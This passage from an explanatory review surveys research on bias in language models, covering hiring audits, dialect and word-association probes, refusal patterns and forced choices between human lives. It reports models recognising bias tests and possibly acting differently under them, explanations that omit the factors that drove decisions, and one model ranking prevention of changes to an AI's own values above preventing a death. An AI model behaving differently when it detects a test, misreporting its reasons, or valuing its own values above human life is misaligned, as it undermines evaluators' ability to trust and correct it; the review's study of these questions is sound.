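Lukk doubts that the last reading fully explains the behavior, because a commitment to equal treatment should not depend on how obvious the comparison is. Lukk also argues that the behavior is specific to traits like race and gender. When the requests in an obvious comparison differed only in how they explained the need, the median model split the money equally 3% of the time.

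That second argument is weak because how someone came to need money is arguably relevant to who should get it, whereas a name is not. A better control would vary an irrelevant detail unrelated to race or gender. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The models tied these candidates 100% of the time, just as they tied candidates who differed only in race or gender. They never tied the candidates in disguised comparisons. So the models also treat otherwise identical people equally when they differ in traits that bias tests don't usually cover.

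This makes the charitable reading more plausible, but it does not rule out that the models recognized the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to describe the purpose of the prompts in their own words, the models called the hobby and neighborhood comparisons fairness or bias tests 89% of the time, as often as the racial ones. The models apparently take any set of nearly identical candidates for a test. They described the disguised sets as fairness or bias tests 2% of the time.

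The question format also affected this result. When the models had to choose from fixed answers, they labeled 70% of the disguised sets as fairness tests, but they gave the same label to 74% of similar sets with no demographic contrast. These answers therefore could not show whether the models had spotted the comparison.

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) varied the wording of prompts to make them look more or less like bias tests. They gave six open models descriptions of people with physical traits such as long hair or a moustache, and measured how likely the models were to continue with "he," "she" or "they." Some prompts contained an instruction, and some mentioned gender, for instance by asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word."

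Wording typical of a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied by model. The average shift was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete change. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction. When Gao and Kreiss then made small edits to the prompts of two published gender-bias tests, the scores changed significantly, and the direction of the bias sometimes reversed.

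The researchers do not conclude that the models knew they were being tested. Language models learn which responses go with which kinds of text, and bias tests differ from ordinary writing, so a model could respond differently to them through pattern-matching alone. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" changes both the prompt's resemblance to a test and the question itself, though oddly this wording made "they" *more* likely. Pronoun choices are also fairly different from decisions about money or jobs.

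The evidence so far doesn't support the idea that models hide a prejudice against minorities whenever they detect a test. Lukk's gaps are absolute values, so they don't show which group was favored, and the best-known attempt to make a hiring test more realistic found larger gaps in favor of Black and female candidates.

### Bare prompts and realistic ones

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took real resumes from information technology workers, varied the names and pronouns, and asked eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. One told the model that favoring historically disadvantaged groups was just as unacceptable as discriminating against them. In a simple test, the instructions kept the gaps between groups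 to about two percentage points or less.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include. In some prompts they named the company and described its culture, using text from its public careers page. In others they told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The same anti-bias instructions now failed, with gaps reaching 12 points on average across the four instructions and up to 15 points with a single one. Every gap favored Black over White candidates or women over men. In Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, adding text from Meta's careers page raised the gap in favor of Black candidates from 2 points to 11.

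Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted the careers page's phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which were one possible cause. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

The details also interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. With the Meta text and a one-word answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote a short justification before answering, but returned when the prompt also required a top candidate. The justifications never mentioned race or gender, and Arcuschin and colleagues later found the same omission in other models. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 resumes changed with the candidate's identity, and none of its explanations mentioned this.

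Part of the growth in the gaps may come from the approval rates themselves. In the simple test, the four open models approved 86% to 95% of candidates, which left little room for a difference between groups. Mistral approved 87% in the simple test and 40% in the realistic one. For a small preference on the log-odds scale, the gap in approval rates is roughly the preference times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the approval rate. This factor is about 0.11 at 87% and 0.24 at 40%, so the same preference would have produced a gap about twice as large, but Mistral's gap grew more than fivefold. The added context seems to have strengthened the preference itself, though it is unclear why. Perhaps the prompt looked less like a test, but Karvonen and Marks did not measure that.

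Since instructions were unreliable, the researchers tried changing the models' internal processing. As a model reads text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The method has three steps:

1. Average the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and take the difference. After some rescaling, this gives a direction along which the model's activations encode race. Do the same for gender.
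2. Find the midpoint between the two groups' averages along each direction.
3. While the model reads a resume, move every activation to the midpoint along those directions and leave the rest of it unchanged.

For a single direction, the edit is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v · u is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint. If the activation is already at the midpoint, the term in parentheses is zero and nothing changes.

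The researchers found the directions using the invented decision questions from Tamkin and colleagues' audit, not resumes. The edit still reduced the gaps in the four open models, usually to less than one point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the resume had no name and signaled race through membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college such as Morehouse or a mostly White one such as Emory. This suggests the models were responding to race, not just to particular names.

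The edit had mostly small side effects. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Google's Gemma 3 12B lost the most accuracy, and its approval rate in the realistic test rose from 54% to 67%. Raising the approval rate for White candidates to that of Black candidates would explain only part of that increase, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient in general. To use the method, an employer would need access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

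The test's realism was also limited, because it covered only one field of work and its prompts did not include detailed job descriptions. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to treat a small gap under a bare prompt as evidence that a model will be fair in use.

### Models that search instead of deciding

The best-known result in the other direction comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024). The models significantly favored White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. They favored men's names in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%, and they favored White men over Black men in every comparison.

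Wilson and Caliskan tested retrieval models, not chatbots making hiring decisions. A retrieval model turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a search system can find the documents most similar to a query. The researchers used job descriptions as queries and resumes as documents. They put different names on the resumes, measured how closely each resume's embedding matched the job description's, and selected the top 10%.

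All three models were based on the language model Mistral-7B, but their developers had trained them further for tasks such as search. None of them was asked whom to interview. Training a chatbot to answer such questions fairly would not necessarily change how a retrieval model represents a name. The result is therefore relevant to employers who use this kind of search to find candidates, but it does not contradict the audits of chatbots.

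*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 85.1% figure is the share of tests with a significant preference and does not measure how large the preference was. In one example from the same data, White names had an advantage of about 10% when a model screened accountants.

Even the direction of the bias depended on the choice of names. In the main test, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two groups in the US population. When they used equally common names instead, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. With the original names, shortening the resumes to just a name and job title also raised the share of tests favoring Black names, from 8.6% to 33.3%.

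Language models split text into pieces, and an uncommon name is more likely to be split into several. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) used a set of names in which 16 of the 18 Black-associated names were split into several pieces, compared with 8 of the 18 White-associated names. A racial gap in a retrieval model could therefore come partly from how common the names are or how the model splits them.

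## Do direct questions and indirect cues give opposite answers?

Sometimes they do. In several well-known studies, models showed little or no bias against Black people when a prompt stated their race, but still linked African American speech with worse jobs or the word "black" with unpleasant things. Some researchers concluded that good audit results hide an old prejudice. Newer results fit that conclusion less well, because the contrast is often absent and sometimes reversed.

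In an explicit probe, the model is told a person's group and asked to judge the person. An implicit probe tests what the model associates with a group without openly asking for a judgment. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, use both to test for bias about caste, the hereditary ranking of groups in South Asia. In one explicit item, two people of different castes arrive at a community feast, and the model must name the one who may eat with the village elders. In one implicit item, the model picks the caste that best fills the blank in a sentence about a person whom others considered "pure and sacred".

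That second item still names the castes. Other studies that call themselves implicit never mention a group at all, and signal it through dialect instead. So the word covers two separate changes, one to the cue and one to the question:

| | Prompt asks for a decision | Prompt asks for an association |
|---|---|---|
| Group stated | Which person should join the feast? | Which caste fits "pure and sacred"? |
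| Group signaled indirectly | Which job suits the writer of this dialect text? | Which adjectives suit that writer? |

Hiring audits that use names fall between the two rows, since a name suggests a group without stating it.

### Dialects and accents

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the main source of the idea of a hidden prejudice. The researchers adapted the matched-guise technique, in which listeners rate recordings of one speaker using different accents. They gave language models texts in African American English and in Standard American English, some of them matched in meaning, and compared the models' predictions about the speakers.

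Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* describes tests of models including GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of them now old. When prompts used African American English without mentioning race, the models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in invented murder cases, chose the death penalty for them more often. When prompts named African Americans openly, the same models described them much more positively. Training on human feedback widened this difference. Kalluri accused the developers of "playing whack-a-mole", fixing only what critics had pointed out.

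A penalty for dialect may reflect assumptions about schooling, class or formality rather than race. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment that Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji designed to address this problem. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open models judged each writer as a tenant, a neighbor and a roommate. The two Nigerian varieties differ in prestige, but both suggest that the speaker is probably Black, so comparing them helps separate the effect of prestige from that of race. The models attached different stereotypes to different varieties.

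In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, an interview with Smith (2026), Abdullah explains that ordinary tests of output miss this bias because it is in the probabilities the model assigns to words, not in the text it writes. For the same reason, a landlord who reads only the model's final answer would see an effect only if the shift in probabilities was large enough to change that answer.

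*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, 2025) found that every model tested linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives and made biased decisions about them. Stating that a person speaks a dialect produced more bias than showing the model text in that dialect, which is the opposite of the result for African American English. Naming a group openly therefore doesn't always make a model less biased. Perhaps it does so mainly for groups that developers have worked to protect from bias, and few developers have done that work for Bavarians.

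Accent studies use models that process recorded speech directly. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) found that such models mostly could not name the accent they heard, yet gave slightly less helpful answers to Eastern European voices. It is hard to say the models were hiding a view of a group they mostly couldn't identify.

In *VIBE* (2026), the effect of accent on the models' answers also varied by task. It was largest when they gave advice and smallest when they reviewed job candidates. On a collection of recordings from 24 speakers, the average disparity scores for these tasks were 8.25 and 1.97. The scores measure how much the answers differ, but not which accent gets better ones. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that nine models were "relatively robust" to demographic factors, but much more sensitive to the language of a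 question and the order of its answer options.

### Word associations

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models that passed the usual bias tests. GPT-4 correctly declined to choose between two people 98% of the time when a question gave too little information to tell, for instance, which of them had been lazy at work. It also showed minimal differences between groups on 70 yes-or-no decisions.

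The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models lists of words and had them write one of two group labels after each. In one example, GPT-4 assigned fourteen school subjects to "boy" or "girl". Five of the seven subjects it gave to girls were humanities or arts, and five of the seven it gave to boys were sciences. The bias score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

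A score of 0 means no association, 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype, and −1 means every pairing reverses it. In a race example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives a score of 1. Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes showed up.

At least some of the perfect score in the race example may come from the words "black" and "white" themselves. Both are also color words, and English has used them for bad and good in ways that have nothing to do with people. The bias was smaller when African names replaced the word "black", and the models showed none against Asian or Hispanic names.

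Bai and colleagues also tested decisions. The model wrote short profiles of two candidates, for example one Black and one White, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to give the White candidate the executive job. Its association scores predicted these decisions. When the score was one point higher, the odds of a decision against the marginalized group were about 2.7 times as high.

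This is the best evidence that word associations matter for behavior, but it has a serious weakness. In this analysis, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so it could see its word pairings when it made the decision. A model that has just paired Julia with weddings may send her to the wedding workshop to be consistent. The researchers caution that the decisions closely mirror the association test, which limits what we can infer from them about ordinary use.

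The bias shrank when GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. For favorable assignments, the yes-to-no ratio was 0.97 for marginalized groups and 0.93 for others, so GPT-4 leaned slightly against the stereotype. For unfavorable assignments in the same experiment, the ratios were 0.85 and 0.59, so GPT-4 was still more likely to put members of marginalized groups in the worse role.

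### Reasoning models

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) tested five models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Each prompt gave the model a name to sort and a sorting rule, such as putting men under "career" and women under "family", or the reverse. The study ignored the answers and counted the tokens, or fragments of text, that the model produced before answering. This imitates the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much people slow down when a rule goes against a familiar association.

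OpenAI's o3-mini used about 53% more tokens when the rule went against the association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B showed the same tendency on most of the ten tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse on race and gender, using more tokens when the rule followed the stereotype. Claude often recognized the test and discussed bias in 88% of its reasoning, but the researchers found that this recognition did not explain the reversal.

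All five models also used more tokens when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, which few people would call a prejudice that needs correcting. The extra tokens may only reflect a conflict between the instruction and the way words usually appear together, and they are weak evidence of how the model would treat an applicant.

A model's association score can also vary with how the model is run. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning on step-by-step reasoning cut the bias on association tests by up to 91% in some settings.

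### The same models on seven tasks

Kumar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of explicit and implicit probes. They gave seven models about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias, including caste, religion, accent and political affiliation, across seven tasks. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the response matched the stereotype, and they treat 0.5 as neutral.

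Their summary is that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones, with scores up to 0.43 apart for the same model and groups. The detailed results don't bear this out. Here are two of the models:

| Task | Type of probe | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two people | Explicit | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Pick the more plausible sentence | Explicit | 0.16 | 0.70 |
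| Write a short comparison | In between | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Complete a sentence | Implicit | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Fill in a blank | Implicit | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Continue a story | Implicit | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Assign two people to roles | Implicit | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The 0.43 is the difference between GPT-5.4-mini's scores of 1.00 for choosing between two people and 0.57 for completing sentences. That model followed stereotypes *more* on the explicit task. Averaged over tasks, the explicit score was higher in four of the seven models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the summary better, with scores of 0.16 for plausible sentences and 0.87 for sentence completion, but it scored 0.91 on the other explicit task.

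The scores vary more within each type of probe than between the two types, partly because of how the tasks are scored. The story task offers three continuations (stereotyped, neutral and irrelevant), so random picking would score about 0.33, and a model that always chose the neutral continuation would score 0. A low score shows that the model favored the marginalized group in the role task, where one person gets the better job and the other the worse, but not in the story task. On the role task, which is meant to expose hidden stereotypes, GPT-5.4-mini gave the better job to the marginalized person about 93% of the time.

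Kumar and colleagues also found that models refuse to link marginalized groups with bad traits more often than they refuse to link privileged groups with good ones. In the fill-in-the-blank task, the models refused 8.7% of negative prompts about caste, where the expected answer to a word like "polluted" was a low caste. They refused 1.0% of positive prompts, where the expected answer to a word like "pure" was Brahmin, traditionally the highest caste. For race, they refused 13.6% of negative prompts and 3.4% of positive ones.

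Because of this asymmetry, audits that look only for insults can miss a model that ranks groups through praise alone. But the asymmetry is modest, and "refuses somewhat more often" would be a fairer description than "refuses". Even for race, the models answered more than 86% of the negative prompts, and when they did, they nearly always chose the stereotypical group.

### Refusals that look neutral

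The stereotype score and Lee and Lai's main analysis both leave out refusals. In Lee and Lai's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused mostly when the rule followed a stereotype, while o3-mini refused mostly when the rule went against one. Including o3-mini's refusals made its racial bias look larger.

A refusal can also do harm. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) measured this with a guessing game in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and the model must estimate which urn is being used. The model sees one chip, and another participant reports the color of a second. The reports are true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know that and must rate the participant's reliability from 0 to 1.

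A reliability of 0.5 makes the report worthless, because a "red" report would then be equally likely from either urn. The researchers kept the chips and reports the same and changed only the description of the participant. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered exactly 0.5 for 46% of the participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it gave any other figure, the averages were 0.85 and 0.81. Overall reliability combines the two kinds of answer:

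Black: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69

White: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78

An auditor who discarded the 0.5s as non-answers would report a small preference for Black participants, but counting them turns that preference into a larger disadvantage. For male professors, the two effects canceled out. The model gave 0.5s to 27% of the Black professors and 10% of the white ones, yet both groups averaged 0.77, so an audit that compared only averages would have found equal treatment.

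Arnold and colleagues call this invisibilization, after a Latin American term for leaving Black and Indigenous people out of the categories a society uses to count its population. The prompt had defined 0.5 as "no information", which might have encouraged that answer, but the racial difference remained when the researchers removed the definition.

The effect varies by model. GPT-5.6 Terra, the larger OpenAI model, set aside white participants more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant racial difference in the main comparison. Claude Opus 5 never set anyone aside and rated Black participants 2 to 5 points more reliable on a 100-point scale. For Claude Fable 5.1, a safety filter blocked the prompts for 66% of Black participants and 41% of white participants before the model could answer.

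The word used for a group also mattered. The OpenAI model's explanations for setting aside a "Black" participant mentioned identity 65% of the time. In Spanish, the figure was 70% for *afrodescendiente* and zero for *negro*. The model set aside 67% of participants described as "Indigenous" but almost never gave identity as the reason. Models were also more likely to ignore a participant described as left-handed, so part of the behavior is a reaction to any irrelevant description.

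Instructions meant to improve the results made them worse. Warning Luna at low effort that reports are not always accurate raised the share it set aside from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. Telling it to ignore the description made it set aside most people in every group. Feedback after each round on whether the report had been true did help, reducing the racial difference in stated reliability to below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of five setups.

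### A hidden stereotype, or a different measurement?

The first interpretation is that post-training taught models to answer recognizable questions well but left the underlying stereotype unchanged. The dialect experiments are the strongest evidence for this because they tested decisions as well as associations, and choosing the death penalty more often goes beyond knowing that a stereotype exists.

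But if stating a person's race suppressed a general prejudice against Black people, subtler cues should reveal it, and often they don't. Arcuschin and colleagues found preferences for minority applicants that the models' reasoning never mentioned. When Karvonen and Marks made hiring prompts more realistic, the gaps in favor of Black candidates grew. GPT-5.4-mini favored marginalized people on an implicit task and followed stereotypes on an explicit one. The urn game also fits this explanation poorly, because GPT-5.6 Luna disadvantaged Black participants without rating them as less honest.

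Alternatively, the probes may measure different things, and none of them may reveal the model's true attitude. An association test may mostly measure knowledge of a culture. In their role task, Kumar and colleagues told the model to go by "common societal perceptions", so a model that reports those perceptions accurately gets a biased score. A model needs such knowledge to do useful work. Bai and colleagues point out that a model with no associations might be unable to detect a stereotype in someone else's writing. Dialect also signals more than race, much as names can signal social class. The preference for a formal tone that Arcuschin and colleagues found in some loan decisions could by itself put dialect writers at a disadvantage.

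This second reading fits the newer evidence better, though the first remains plausible for the older models in the dialect experiments. A dialect penalty is harmful under either reading. A preference for Black-sounding names elsewhere does not compensate a tenant who loses an apartment over a message written in African American English.

Data on real outcomes could help decide between the readings, but rejection rates alone are not enough. *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring* (Sunil, 2026) reports that AI hiring tools may disproportionately reject Black and Asian applicants. But real applicants differ in more than race, and many hiring tools are not language models.

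A better test would use a working system, such as an employer's or rental platform's. The company could run copies of real applications through its model, randomly varying whether a statement, a name or a dialect indicates the applicant's group, and including a low-prestige dialect with no link to race. Researchers would record the final decisions, count refusals as outcomes, and measure each model's associations in separate sessions. If the models have a hidden stereotype, those with stronger associations should treat Black applicants worse whenever a name or dialect replaces the explicit statement. If the probes measure different things, association scores should predict little, and names and dialect should keep producing gaps in different directions. With an open model, researchers could also remove its internal representation of race, as Karvonen and Marks did, to see whether the dialect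 penalty also disappears.

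## What do forced choices between human lives reveal?

Forced choices show that many models tend to save some groups over others, but they are a poor guide to how strong that tendency is. In the best-known results, a model values one life as much as ten or twenty others. Those ratios depend heavily on how they are calculated, the words used for each group, and whether the model may answer that two lives are equal.

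Most audits test for a group preference in one kind of decision, such as hiring. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer a model's values more generally from many choices between outcomes. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and ran separate experiments on whose lives the models would save.

### From paired choices to an exchange rate

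The life-saving experiments have five steps:

1. Write outcomes that combine a group with a number, such as saving 10 people in Japan from a terminal illness.
2. Show the model two outcomes, ask which implied state of the world it would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B". Repeat the question, usually ten times, and swap the order, since models can favor a position here as they do in hiring tests.
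3. Give each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome.
4. For each group, fit a curve that relates utility to the number of people saved.
5. Use the curves to work out how many people from one group the model treats as equal to one person from another. This figure is the exchange rate.

The third step has to allow for inconsistent answers. It treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is then

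P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a difference of zero into a 50% chance and larger differences into chances closer to 100%. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the model's choices.

The curve in the fourth step is

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of people saved. Since ln 1 = 0, the intercept b is the utility of saving one person. The slope a measures how much the model responds to saving more people.

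Suppose two groups have intercepts b₁ and b₂ and the same slope a. The model treats N₁ people from group 1 as equal to N₂ people from group 2 when

a ln N₁ + b₁ = a ln N₂ + b₂

Rearranging gives ln(N₂/N₁) = (b₁ − b₂)/a, and therefore

N₂/N₁ = exp((b₁ − b₂)/a)

If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the number of people, and a single figure can only summarize it.

### How a small difference becomes twenty to one

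The slope is in the denominator of an exponent, so it strongly affects the exchange rate. For example, if a hypothetical model's utility for saving one person is 0.3 higher for group 1 than for group 2, and the slope is 0.1, the exchange rate is exp(0.3/0.1) = exp(3), or about 20 people from group 2 for one from group 1. The next table keeps the difference at 0.3 and varies the slope. Its last column assumes that the two variances add up to 1.

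| Slope | People from group 2 equal to one from group 1 | How often the model saves ten people over one from the same group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 59% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 99% |

In every row, the model picks group 1 about 62% of the time when the numbers of people are equal. That is a real preference, but few people would describe it as valuing one life as much as twenty. The exchange rate in the top row is so large because the number of people barely affects that model's choices. It saves ten people over one only 59% of the time, so it takes many extra people to offset a slight preference for group 1. Ignoring numbers would be a serious fault in a system that dispatches ambulances, but it is a different fault from valuing one group above another, and an exchange rate combines the two.

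The exponent also magnifies errors. If the true difference in the example were 0.2, the ratio would be about 7 instead of 20. Mazeika and colleagues dropped any group whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 for a single point. The intercept is more accurate than that because the curve is fitted to many points, and they report very close fits for GPT-4o on a related question about well-being. Still, a ratio is hard to interpret without its slope and a margin of error.

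Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who reran parts of the experiment, noticed that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked a smaller sum of money above a larger one. Mantas Mazeika replied that the team compared only a sample of the possible pairs to save money, and that comparing every pair usually ranked the sums correctly.

### Which lives did the models favor?

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ranked lives by country, from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. It valued one Nigerian life as much as about 20 American lives, and one Japanese life as much as about 10 American lives. In a separate experiment on religion, it treated one atheist life as equal to about 10 Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues call such results morally concerning and add that the model may deny having these preferences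 if asked directly.

The country ranking mostly puts poorer countries first, which loosely fits a preference for disadvantaged groups. But Japan is far richer than most of the world and ranks well above the United States, and it isn't obvious whether atheists or Christians count as the disadvantaged group.

In October 2025, a blogger who writes as Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and added race, sex and immigration status. The racial results for four of the models were:

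| Model | White lives equal to one Black life | White lives equal to one South Asian life |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Grok 4 Fast | about 1 | about 1 |

GPT-5 treated all the nonwhite groups almost equally but treated white people differently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 behaved similarly. Arctotherium believes that xAI deliberately made Grok 4 Fast even-handed, but this is a guess based on the views of the company's owner, Elon Musk.

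Every model favored saving women over men, though by smaller ratios than for race. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated one woman as worth about 1.5 men, and GPT-5 Mini treated one woman as worth 4.35.

The results for immigration status are the strangest, and they cast doubt on the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other category in the test, at more than 40 times the value of native-born Americans. It valued "illegal aliens" below every category except officers of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The two phrases describe the same people, so the wording alone changed the value of their lives by a factor of more than 40. For GPT-5, the factor was about 11.

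A model with a settled view of how much these people's lives are worth would not change its answer when the label changed. A more likely explanation is that the model responds to the label's tone. Americans who write "undocumented immigrants" tend to be more sympathetic than those who write "illegal aliens", so the text around the two phrases usually differs in tone. "White people" may have a similar problem, because much writing that names white people as a group is about racism or privilege. The racial ratios would then partly measure how people use the word "white". A test that uses one label per group can't show how large this effect is. An auditor could check by describing each group in several ways, such as by ancestry or by name, and seeing whether the ranking holds.

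### Lives, or news about lives?

Nostalgebraist mainly objects to the wording of the question. The prompt presents the options as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. This amounts to asking which news is better, and news can be good or bad for reasons unrelated to the worth of the person in it.

Nostalgebraist gives the example of someone recovering from malaria. In Nigeria this is plainly good news, because the disease is common there and only the recovery is surprising. The same news from the United States is surprising because the person had malaria at all, which may mean there is an outbreak. A sensible person could therefore prefer the Nigerian news while valuing both lives equally.

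Mazeika accepted part of this description. The team had meant the model to judge each outcome against an assumed normal state of the world, and Mazeika considers "valuing lives" a fair name for the result. But the experiment asked about terminal illness, which kills people in every country, so the model learns little about the world from being told that some Americans are terminally ill. Mazeika also said that the team had tried adding the words "who would otherwise die" to make sure differences in health care weren't affecting the answers.

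Nostalgebraist replied that the published code appeared to draw the country chart from the version without those words. In Nostalgebraist's own runs, the gaps between countries were much smaller when the prompt stated explicitly that only one of the two events would happen.

Mazeika is probably right that the malaria example doesn't fully apply to terminal illness. News value also can't explain why "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" got different values, since the news is identical. But the rerun doesn't depend on the malaria example. If a clearer description of the choice removes much of the gap, the original gap, whatever its cause, was not a good estimate of how the model would choose between lives.

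### What happens when the model can call lives equal?

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated a comparison of this kind with an added option for indifference, and the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate. Indifference between two groups of equal size implies an exchange rate of one, so the unequal rates seem to depend on leaving that option out.

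Mazeika and colleagues had already considered indifference. They noticed that GPT-4o sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome came first. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, for example, it picked "A" in both orders, although it always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They concluded that always picking "A" indicates indifference between the outcomes. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict the model's other choices better.

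This is a good answer to the objection that the utilities are only position effects. It doesn't fully answer Khan and colleagues, because a model can lean slightly toward one group and still pick equality as the best option. A forced choice reveals the lean, as it did when models had to pick one of two matched CVs. Adding a neutral option tests whether the lean is strong enough to override a principle of equal treatment.

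Which format is better depends on how the model will be used. The neutral option may make a model look fairer than it is, as the obvious comparisons in Lukk's crowdfunding experiment may have done. But very few real decisions require a one-letter choice between two groups that differ only in race. If a hospital uses a model that can flag a tie and pass it to a doctor, the result with the neutral option is more relevant, whereas the forced choice is more relevant if the software must always put someone first.

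During the debate over the paper, Mazeika reported that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and suggested thinking of the two results as fast and slow values. A model that chooses who gets treatment would probably reason first, because reasoning models are cheap and do better on most tasks, though some people expect models to skip reasoning in emergencies, where speed counts. But reasoning does not reliably remove group preferences. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, it removed the racial gaps under only some prompts.

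### Changing the task around the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt would change the utilities. They translated it into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabeled the options and placed pages of software code before it. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes, none of which gave the model a different reason for choosing.

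*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the model's reason for choosing. In four conditions, the model had to pick an option in order to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth condition had no task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, compared 50 outcomes in every condition and could reason briefly before each choice.

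The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between conditions. The average similarity between two conditions was 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings, because models nearly always ranked saving a life above receiving money, and money above debt. The ranking was much less stable among the outcomes about human life, which differed in the region where someone was saved. For these, similarity between the two most different conditions was 0.71 on average and 0.42 for the Chinese model Qwen3-30B. So the part of the ranking that bears on group preferences is among the parts that depend most on the task.

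The task also changed the trade-offs. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the smallest. For human life against money, it was about 1.9 times the smallest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article.

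Trhlik and colleagues use "exchange rate" to mean one outcome's utility divided by another's, not the number of lives derived above. The factor of 2.47 therefore can't serve as a margin of error for a claim like "20 American lives". The true margin could well be wider, because the exponent turns small changes in utility into large changes in the number of lives. Their measure can also be distorted, because dividing by a utility close to zero gives a huge ratio. This is less of a problem for the median than for the extremes, which exceed a factor of 100 in one model.

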